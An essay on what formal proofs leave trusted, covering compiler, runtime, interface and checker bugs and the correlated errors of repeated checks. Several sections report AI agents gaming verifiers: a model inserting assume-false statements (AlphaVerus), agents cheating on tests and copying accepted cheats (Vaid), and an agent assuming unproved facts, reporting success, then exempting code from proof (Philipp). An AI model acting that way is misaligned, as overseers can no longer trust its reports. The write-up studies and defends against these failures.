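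Lean4Lean's larger aim is to prove the kernel correct, which would be better than any number of tests. In 2024 Carneiro reported that Lean4Lean, his checker, could handle all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because he wrote it in Lean, people can prove theorems about it. He began by writing down Lean's rules precisely and proving basic facts about them. While doing this, he found an error in his earlier pen-and-paper work on Lean's logic and had to downgrade several of its theorems to conjectures. His argument that the logic is consistent survived because it can be made another way, but verifying the checker requires some form of those conjectures.

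As of September 2026, nested data types, where the Collatz bug occurred, were still among the main parts of Lean4Lean without a formal treatment. The con-leche checker already has a soundness proof, but it is more restrictive about its input. In the Arena, it made no wrong decisions but declined 9 of the 247 tests that have a right answer. It is also a Lean program, so its proof doesn't cover faults in the runtime it depends on.

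## Checking that what was proved is what runs

To run on a processor, a proved program relies on a compiler, a runtime library, hand-written code that passes data in and out of the proved part, and an operating system. A fault in any of them can make the program misbehave even though the proof is still valid.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Ordinary compilers have bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325, found over three years with a tool called Csmith.

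1. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the program's variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program, and a script runs each translation.
3. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the odd one out is the likely culprit.

The hard part is writing programs that have only one correct answer, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as reading through a null pointer, and gives compilers a choice about another 52. Csmith analyses each program while writing it and adds checks to the code so that no result depends on these operations. The method would miss a mistake that every compiler made, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

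"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, both widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 into code that treated 1 as greater. A sort with a mistranslated comparison would put items in the wrong order, even though the proof about its source code was still correct. Programmers often switch off optimisation to avoid compiler bugs, but 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with it off.

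Those counts are from 2011, and the developers have fixed most of the GCC and LLVM bugs. But new compilers keep appearing. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks. As of February, nobody had proved it correct.

Anyone relying on a proof about source code should find out which compiler version and settings produced the program, and test that exact build.

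### Where CompCert's bugs were

CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, did much better. Csmith found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, which reads the C text before the stages that the proof covers. Two other bugs produced instructions containing a number too big for its 16-bit field, because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on its size. The assembler rejected those instructions, so they did no harm. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

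Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. The main developer responded to their bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, six processor-years of testing the new version had found no wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) went through the later bugs stage by stage in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* and found none in a proved part.

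| Stage | Does the proof cover it? | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the C text | Partly | Measured the wrong one of two variables with the same name, so an array got 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Optimising and choosing instructions | Yes | None found |
| Expanding compound operations, such as copying a block of memory | No | Wrong code on four processor families, after a faulty test for whether two registers were the same |
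| Printing the instructions as text | No | Some multiply-and-add instructions had their inputs in the wrong order |
| Assembling and linking, with outside tools | No | None reported |

Most of the bugs were in the expanding and printing stages. Monniaux and Boulmé attributed them to tedious code that nobody had tested systematically. They found no bugs in the step that translates CompCert from Coq into the programming language OCaml, although researchers have worked hard to remove the need to trust that step.

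For certain operations, CompCert's description of the processor omitted registers that the operation overwrites. These omissions were harmless when they were found because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against the faulty description, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

The theorem also applies only if the source program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined. A program that reads past the end of an array gets no guarantee, so somebody has to show separately that the source program has no such errors. Some compiler settings switch on features that the proof doesn't cover, so they are worth checking too.

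### Checking one translation at a time

Proving a whole compiler correct takes years. Another approach is to leave the translator unproved and check each translation it makes.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a system for nuclear reactors that uses both methods. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, a generator turns it into C, and CompCert compiles the C. Nobody has proved the generator correct. Instead, a separate program checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that each block runs after the ones that feed it. CompCert starts only if this check succeeds. The checker must share no source code with the generator, because a fault common to both could hide an error.

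Berard and Kreckel also worked on the memory-copying operation in the table above. In a modified version of CompCert, a proved step breaks each copy into pieces small enough for simple, fixed translations, which leaves much less code to trust. The change also made the routines that bring signals into the diagram's calculations run 1.64 times as fast on average. The company must still do some practical and administrative work before it can use the new compiler in its product.

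Joining a proof about C code to a verified compiler can leave a gap if the two define C differently, so it is worth checking that they agree. Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, argued against relying on the verified compiler CompCert to complete seL4's proof. CompCert uses a different logic, and he couldn't be certain that it gives C the same meaning as seL4's own proofs do. He preferred to check the output of the ordinary compiler GCC.

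AI has not yet made it routine to check that what was proved is what runs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports an attempt in July to prove that hand-optimised machine code matched functions written in Lean. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the blogger nor several language models could do it for larger ones.

### The runtime under lean-zip

Lean's runtime includes unverified C++ code. In April 2026 a blogger had Claude attack lean-zip, the verified version of zlib from de Moura's talk. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it believed to be correct (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

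Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run a target on huge numbers of altered inputs to detect failures. After about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs, they had found two faults.

- *In Lean's runtime.* To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added the size of a header to the size requested. If the request was close to the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped round to a small one. The runtime then reserved a few bytes and could write far more than that into them. Every version of Lean 4 had this fault.
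- *In lean-zip's archive reader.* The reader took the size of a compressed file from the archive's own header and tried to reserve that much memory, without comparing it with the size of the archive. A tiny file that claimed to be enormous crashed the program. No theorem covered this part of lean-zip.

Lean's developers repaired the runtime on 14 April, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). They also added checks so that similar overflows would cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

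The fuzzers found no memory errors in the proved code. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, which is what the theorem states. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory corruption, which the Lean language largely prevents with or without a proof. The theorem also covers only inputs smaller than about a gigabyte, although de Moura's talk described the code as proved correct "for every possible input".

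On Hacker News, several readers objected that the post's title misleadingly suggested that Lean had accepted a bad proof. They pointed out that the proof will stand unchanged once the developers repair the runtime. One reader compared the title to finding a bug in a file that no test covered and announcing that the test suite had ruled out bugs. Someone who appeared to be the blogger replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target, since a person who loses money through a buffer overflow will take little comfort from learning that the fault was in the runtime.

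The objectors were right about the title, since the theorem was never in doubt. But a company that opens archives sent by strangers runs the whole program, so it needs to know which modules have no theorems and which version of the runtime it is using, and it should fuzz the finished program. Runtime faults can matter even to people who only check proofs, if those proofs use native evaluation. cmlsharp, Wieser and colleagues (2025) call the soundness bugs in native evaluation well known.

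### Code between the proof and the outside world

A verified program that uses a network or disk needs code to connect it, and usually nobody proves anything about that code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each spreads its work over several computers that must keep their data consistent. The study found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the connecting code, two in specifications and three in the verification tools.

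Most of the 11 came from assumptions about the network or the operating system that turned out to be false.

- Verdi's server expected a single read from a network connection to return a whole request. The operating system may return only part of one, and the server then crashed.
- Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new version, so a crash between the two steps lost everything in the saved copy.
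- If Verdi couldn't open its saved data when restarting, it concluded that there was none. A temporary error, such as having too many files open, could make it start again with data missing.
- Chapar assumed that the network never lost or repeated a message, but sent its messages by a method that allows both. A repeated message could replace new data with old.

Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. That is true, but the system they built didn't meet that condition.

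One crash happened inside code that Coq had generated from the proved part of Verdi. When a computer rejoined the group more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory for its nested calls. The proof didn't cover memory use. CompCert has a related weakness, because it assumes a program's requests for memory always succeed.

Two of the tool bugs together hid a failed verification. IronFleet came with incompatible library files, which made its automatic prover crash. The build tool read the summary line, which listed no errors, and stopped before reaching the message about the crash. It then reported success, as it would have even for a program that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues recommend occasionally giving the verification tools a false claim to make sure they reject it. The test should run on the same machines, with the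 same settings, as the real verification.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in how the three systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, even though they looked specifically for such bugs during more than eight months of work. Protocols like these are hard to program correctly, and a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs.

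In the mailing-list discussion *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that this is the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, which the study can't show. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample. About 70% of the reports concerned storage or management tools, and the verified prototypes had far fewer features of that kind. Proof seems to have removed a class of bug that is difficult but not the most common.

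The connecting code and other interface components were typically only a few hundred lines, so a person can read them. The operating system is much harder to inspect. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, separates trusted parts that have a formal model, often including the processor, from those that have none, often including the operating system. People can compare a model with the part it describes, but when there is no model they have to rely mostly on testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes the operating system behave in permitted but awkward ways, such as repeating messages, writing only part of a file or returning an unexpected error. Together with their other tests, it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

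A proof can sometimes extend to the processor. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's detailed design follows a roughly 700-line description of part of the RISC-V instruction set. Users no longer have to trust the design, but they still have to trust the models of memory and the outside world, the proof assistant's kernel, and the program that prints the circuit in a standard hardware language. Given CompCert's record, it seems wise to test that last program carefully.

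### Proofs that the build skipped

In early February 2026 the security consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes formal verification as a source of high assurance. In release builds of one library, hpke-rs, a message counter could wrap around to zero. The library would then reuse a number that must never repeat under the same key, much as devices did in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi.

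Cryspen replied a week later, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* quotes parts of the reply. Cryspen said one fault was in fallback code for a processor-specific instruction and another was in "an unverified wrapper". It wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code" and said it would be very interested to hear of any. According to Symbolic Software, the reply did not address four other vulnerabilities, including the counter.

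Symbolic Software then reported three mistakes in material that Cryspen described as verified. They concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys.

- The specification rounded incorrectly when decompressing numbers, so that decompressing 0 didn't always give 0.
- The specification of encryption left out a mathematical transformation that the standard requires.
- A supporting lemma claimed that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit.

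The code that runs handled both operations correctly, so an attempt to prove that it met the faulty specification should have failed and exposed the mistakes. According to Symbolic Software, this didn't happen because the build accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. The module with the false lemma was on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default, and none of the project's automated checks turned them back on. Cryspen's status page still listed that module as fully verified.

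Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected the fixes it submitted, and that Cryspen's chief executive later copied the fixes in under his own name.

Cryspen's claim holds if "verified code" means code whose proof somebody has checked, because none of the three mistakes made such code give a wrong answer. But "verified" had a broader meaning on the status page. A customer can settle the matter without taking either side by running the complete verification on a clean copy, with every module switched on, and searching the build settings for exceptions.

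### A compiler that hides a change

These faults were all accidental. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a deliberate fault that no one could find by reading source code.

Developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of the same compiler. Suppose someone alters the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. When it compiles its own source code, it also adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker then restores the original source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program finds nothing wrong, but every new compiler built from the altered one contains both alterations.

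A proof about the source code doesn't help against an altered compiler, because the source code is correct. Verified tools are exposed too. The OCaml compiler translates CompCert into a working program, so an altered OCaml compiler could alter CompCert. According to de Moura, Lean is written in Lean, so the same concern applies there.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a way to detect such an attack, called diverse double-compiling, and he developed it further in his 2009 doctoral thesis. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler can reproduce itself exactly by compiling its own source code. The tester also needs a second compiler for the same language.

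1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result has different machine instructions from the suspect, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new output with the suspect compiler, byte by byte.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, it translates programs exactly as the compiler from step 1 does, so the output of step 2 is an exact copy of the suspect. If the suspect contains a hidden change, the compiler from step 1 doesn't add that change to the output of step 2, so the output doesn't match the suspect.

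The method depends on several assumptions.

- The second compiler has to translate this particular source code correctly, without adding a matching hidden change. It can have other bugs.
- Compiling the same source code twice must give the same bytes. A compiler that records the time of day in its output would cause a false alarm.
- The tester must have the source code and settings that really produced the suspect compiler.
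- The computer that runs the test, and the program that compares the files, must not be part of the attack.

Wheeler formally proved that the method works under his assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, so it needs investigation. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the attacker left the change in the source, both copies will contain it, and someone has to find it by reading the source or trying to prove it correct.

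## Working out how much confidence repeated checks add

Wheeler's test works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden change as the first. Similarly, a second proof checker or AI reviewer helps only with errors that the first one doesn't share. A short formula shows how much shared errors reduce the confidence that a second check adds.

Suppose provers send many submissions to a checker, and call a submission correct if it really proves the statement that comes with it. Let p be the share of submissions that are correct, t the rate at which the checker accepts correct ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The chance that an accepted submission is correct is

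pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all submissions that are both correct and accepted. The denominator is that share plus the share that are wrong but accepted.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 100,000 submissions are correct (p = 0.01), and the checkers accept every correct one (t = 1).

| Checking | Wrong submissions accepted, out of 99,000 | Chance that an accepted one is correct |
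|---|---|---|
| One checker, f = 0.00001 | About 1 | 0.999 |
| One checker, f = 0.01 | 990 | 0.50 |
| Two checkers, each with f = 0.01, whose errors are independent | About 10 | 0.99 |
| Two checkers, where the second accepts a fifth of the first's false passes | 198 | 0.83 |

The value of f can rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 without any change to the checker's code. Suppose any single attempt to prove a false claim has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the checker. If a prover makes 1,000 independent attempts at each false claim and submits whatever passes, about 1% of the false claims will be accepted, because 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 is about 0.01. So f depends on how many attempts provers make as well as on the checker.

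The result also depends on p, the share of submissions that are correct. If p were 0.5, acceptance by a single checker with an f of 0.01 would already give 0.99. A smaller share of submissions are correct for a famous open problem than for a routine lemma, so an accepted proof of the open problem deserves less confidence.

In the last row, all 198 false passes might come from a flaw that every available checker shares. Adding more checkers would then leave the figure at 0.83. A misformalised statement is the extreme case, because every kernel receives the same wrong statement and correctly accepts a proof of it.

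Even two checkers with unrelated bugs offer less protection than the third row suggests if the prover can search for a submission that passes both. The Collatz disproof got past two kernels through two different bugs, while the flaw shared by Lean's official kernel and nanoda was enough on its own to get past both.

### Provers that search for acceptance

An experiment, as well as the arithmetic, supports the idea that provers drift towards whatever passes. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates verified programs from the language Dafny into Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and reuses the translations that pass as examples for its next round. In a run on 100 programs without the system's usual filters, the model added a debugging statement to one program that makes the verifier assume a falsehood, after which anything passes. That program became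 an example for later rounds, and soon the model was using the statement in every program.

A text search can block that statement, but the model went on to use subtler tricks. It left gaps in the specifications or used rarer debugging features, such as one that permits infinite loops. The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, from 2024. Showing it what had passed before was enough to produce these tricks, without any retraining during the experiment.

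*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that prompts a model to add proof annotations to a Rust program without changing the program or its specification. A filter rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates (12.4%) as unsafe, meaning that the model had changed the code or the specification. The filter also checks for leftover assumptions.

Some of the changes were probably ordinary cleanup. GPT-4, for instance, tended to tidy up a loop that treated its first step as a special case. The filter still has to reject these candidates, because a proof about the changed program doesn't verify the original. The 12.4% isn't an estimate of f, since some of those candidates would have failed verification anyway.

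The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary programming tests rather than proofs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Such a check makes t 0 in the formula, so the chance that an accepted solution is correct is also 0, no matter how small f is.

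Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, cheating depended heavily on what the agents saw.

- Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, against 4% of those who saw only honest work.
- Of 68 single agents that read one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 did.
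- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.
- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Better checking didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. Such a reviewer has a low f, but the share of wrong submissions reaching it can keep growing.

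These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because honest agents had no way to get their code accepted and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates also depend on the model. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The finding that wrong submissions don't arrive independently does carry over to proofs. If other provers can see that a wrong proof passed, many more that exploit the same flaw may follow.

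### Programs written apart that fail together

Engineers once hoped N-version programming would make software reliable through independence. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested in the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

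At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The average hides large differences between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a Californian program that failed on less than 0.1% of inputs overall failed on all 323. Another Californian program failed 260 times, but never on an input that made any Virginia program fail. The "fifth" in the table above could therefore be anything from none to all, depending on the two checkers chosen.

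About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't blame the specification, which earlier use had debugged.

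The study used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that independence had failed for this problem, and left open whether the technique could still be worthwhile.

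Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

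Changing the language or the tool didn't remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle through them can be far larger than the one needed.

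Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had it.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

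Models' errors also overlap when they judge something instead of writing a program. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

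Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an r of 0.21 among ten judges built on open-weight models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT, Claude and Grok judges, r was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Each of the three was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

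The formula also never gives more than 1/r independent votes, however many judges are added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an r of 0.39 for nine judges from seven model families. That gives about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. "Right" means matching the majority of 100 people on questions about what a sentence implies. People disagree about many of those questions, so the shortfall may be smaller where the answers are clear-cut.

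None of these figures measures how often two kernels share a bug. A kernel follows fixed rules, so its f is surely far below that of a model giving an opinion. The figures apply more directly to steps where models make judgments, such as comparing a specification with a requirement, and to checkers that models write, which could share mistakes much as the missile programs did.

A second AI checker can add confidence even when it shares some of the first's blind spots. In the table, a second checker that also passes a fifth of the errors the first one missed still raises the probability that the work is correct from 0.50 to 0.83. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because blind spots are correlated. That is too strong if it means the extra check is worthless, but confidence would be false if it were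 reported as 0.99, which assumes the two checkers' errors are independent.

### Whether each bug makes the checker stronger

Some proof engineers argue that theorem provers were not designed to withstand hostile input. The people who developed and used them wanted to catch their own mistakes, so the tools include conveniences that an adversary can abuse, such as commands that skip a proof, user-supplied axioms and notation that anyone can redefine. These engineers consider this a serious problem for anyone who trains models on accepted proofs.

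Others reply that proof assistants are still closer to robust than almost anything else one could train a model against. On this view, the remaining holes reflect a lack of effort rather than a deep obstacle. Every bug found makes the checker stronger, because developers can fix it for all users at once. For example, Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, planted defects in a system of AI-written verified checkers to see what would get through. The checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that police the AI agents leaked in six places. He fixed the leaks and measured again.

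The reply is convincing for bugs that people hear about. But if a model finds a bug during training and nobody notices, the checker stays as weak as before and the model is rewarded for exploiting it. Developers of a checker used for training therefore need someone to inspect a sample of accepted proofs, especially any that are surprisingly short or arrive just after the success rate jumps.

The reply is also weaker for specifications than for kernels, because repairing a kernel protects every later proof, while fixing a gap in one program's specification doesn't help with the next program.

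### Making checks more independent

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers deliberately look for causes that could make several parts fail together, then change the design to remove them. For a proof, this means listing what two checkers share, including the statement, the file reader, the runtime, any copied code and the people or models that wrote them. If two kernels read the same exported file through the same faulty reader, the second kernel adds no protection against that reader's errors.

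Two checks that do different jobs usually miss fewer of the same errors than two that do the same job. Running the finished program on real data can expose a wrong specification, which adding another proof kernel never will. A kernel can reject a false proof step that the tests happen to miss.

People who build a second checker should work from the written rules of the logic, not the first checker's code, because copying the code copies its mistakes. Full independence is hard to achieve. Philipp had separate agents build two checkers for most kinds of certificate, using different tools and data structures, but says they were "not isolated", because the agents building the second read the formal theories behind the first.

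Whether AI judges come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as for models from one company. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the majority vote of the three judges from GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so greater independence isn't worthwhile if it lowers accuracy too much.

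Keeping provers from learning from each other's false passes also helps. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings from honest agents reach the team before then. A warning cut cheating to 20% when the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but only to 82% once the record marked it as accepted.

Someone can measure the overlap by collecting wrong submissions that the first checker accepted, from old bugs or deliberate attacks, and counting how many the second accepts too. A small collection gives only a rough estimate. If the second checker rejects all of 30 such submissions, the true overlap could still be about 10%. With the numbers in the table, the chance of a correct result would then be 0.91 instead of 0.99.

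## What happened when AI agents built the verifiers

Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had AI agents write and verify cryptographic and networking software before he built the system of checkers mentioned above. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), he reports that one agent couldn't prove some of what the verifier required, so it told the verifier to assume those facts and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the shortcut. The agent then began exempting code from proof in many places instead.

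That project also contained a mistake that passed every proof. An agent swapped two fields in the formula that SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, uses to derive its keys. No specification covered the order of the fields, and the mistake showed up only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, published in November 2026, Philipp assumed that any agent might make mistakes or cheat. AI agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every specification, proof and line of code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs.

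### A certificate for "no"

Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical queries and relies on z3, a large general-purpose solver, to check them. Each query is, in effect, a search for an input that makes the program violate its specification. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no such input exists, Verus accepts the program.

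When a solver finds such an input, it can display the input for anyone to check. An answer of "unsatisfiable" alone gives people nothing to inspect, and z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs, so Philipp counts that answer only if it comes with a certificate that a verified checker accepts.

His simplest example has four conditions on two values, x and y, each of which is either true or false:

1. x or y
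2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y meets all four conditions. The certificate proves this by adding two lines, each with a hint that lists, in order, the earlier lines to use.

- *Line 5 says that x is true, with the hint 1, 2.* The checker supposes that x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, which makes line 2 false, so x must be true.
- *Line 6 says that there is a contradiction, with the hint 5, 3, 4.* Line 5 makes x true, line 3 then forces y to be true, and line 4 is false.

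The checker never has to search for a proof, so it can be small enough to verify. If a hint doesn't lead to a contradiction, the checker rejects the certificate.

Certificates for z3's answers work the same way, with additional kinds of steps for equations, arithmetic and statements about all values. The agents modified z3 to write these certificates. When z3 can't justify a step, it leaves an explicit gap, and the checker rejects any certificate whose conclusion depends on a gap.

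### Two checkers and a list of what is left

For each certificate format, agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle, proved a checking procedure sound, and used Isabelle to generate a slow checker from it. Other agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Queries about fixed-width machine numbers and floating-point arithmetic have only the Isabelle checker.

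After a specification passes review, Philipp freezes it. An agent working from a frozen specification can report, with evidence, that it is unworkable, but can't edit it. When an agent finishes a piece of work, a different agent reruns all the checks from a clean copy, because Philipp doesn't accept an agent's evidence about its own work.

Each finished program comes with a trust manifest, which lists the unproved assumptions, input readers, output routines and unchecked tools that a user still has to trust, and gives a reason for each. A scanning program compares the code with the manifest and fails if it finds a proof bypass that the manifest doesn't list. The table shows how much of the project's own code and specifications Philipp still trusts, in addition to existing tools such as the Isabelle kernel and the Rust compiler.

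| Part | Lines | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Review by a person and by agents |
| Copies of them for Verus | 2,538 | The same, plus tests against the Isabelle checkers |
| Input readers and surrounding code | 7,308 | Tests and some review by agents |
| Code that prints verdicts | 1,150 | Frozen, like the specifications |
| Tools that enforce the process | 1,357 | Tests |

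The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, so reviewing only about 5,100 lines of specification saves a lot of reading. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), which proposes organising software teams in a similar way, estimates that this could cut human review by more than 90%. But 5,100 lines is still a lot for one person to judge, given how often experts misread single-line formulas. The last three rows add up to about 9,800 lines that no person reviewed, although some of that code only reads proofs that a checker then verifies.

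### What the checkers accepted

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 packages of Rust code. For each query, another program generated from Isabelle confirmed that Verus had done the last step of its translation correctly. On one laptop, all this took about as long as Verus's own run.

The perfect score is weak evidence of similar results on other people's code. Three of the packages were the fast checkers themselves, and they accounted for 3,533 of the queries. The other 193 came from 17 small examples. Nine were from a tutorial Philipp had written earlier, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features.

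The checkers' own queries were worth certifying because Verus had relied on z3 to verify the fast checkers, which in turn check z3. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus, so their agreement removes this circularity.

A certified answer doesn't guarantee that Verus generated the right query. Philipp knows of three bugs in the early stages of the Verus version he used, each of which can make Verus accept a false statement. In those cases z3 answers the query correctly, so his system certifies the answer.

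The second large test used clingo, a solver for answer-set programming, in which people describe a problem as a set of rules and the solver looks for solutions. Clingo may report that no solution exists or that its solution is the best possible, and neither claim is easy to check by hand. Of 16,015 runs, 322 used settings that the certificate format doesn't support. Both checkers accepted 15,662 of the remaining 15,693. During development, the agents had used problems from the same families as those in their acceptance test, so the success rate on unfamiliar problems could be lower.

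### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Comparing the new checkers with established tools exposed soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a claimed contradiction without confirming that the hint led to one. Another misread numbers that begin with a zero, so it could check a different formula from the one in the file. Philipp reported most of the bugs on 18 November, and the developers of clasp, the solver inside clingo, had fixed both of theirs within three days. These bugs are strong evidence for the project because anyone can confirm them without trusting the agents.

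One of the five solvers, Sundance, wrote valid proofs for the wrong problem. A user can tell a solver to assume x = 1, withdraw that assumption, and then tell it to assume x = 2. The second assumption is satisfiable by itself, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and kept both. It answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a correct proof that x can't be both 1 and 2.

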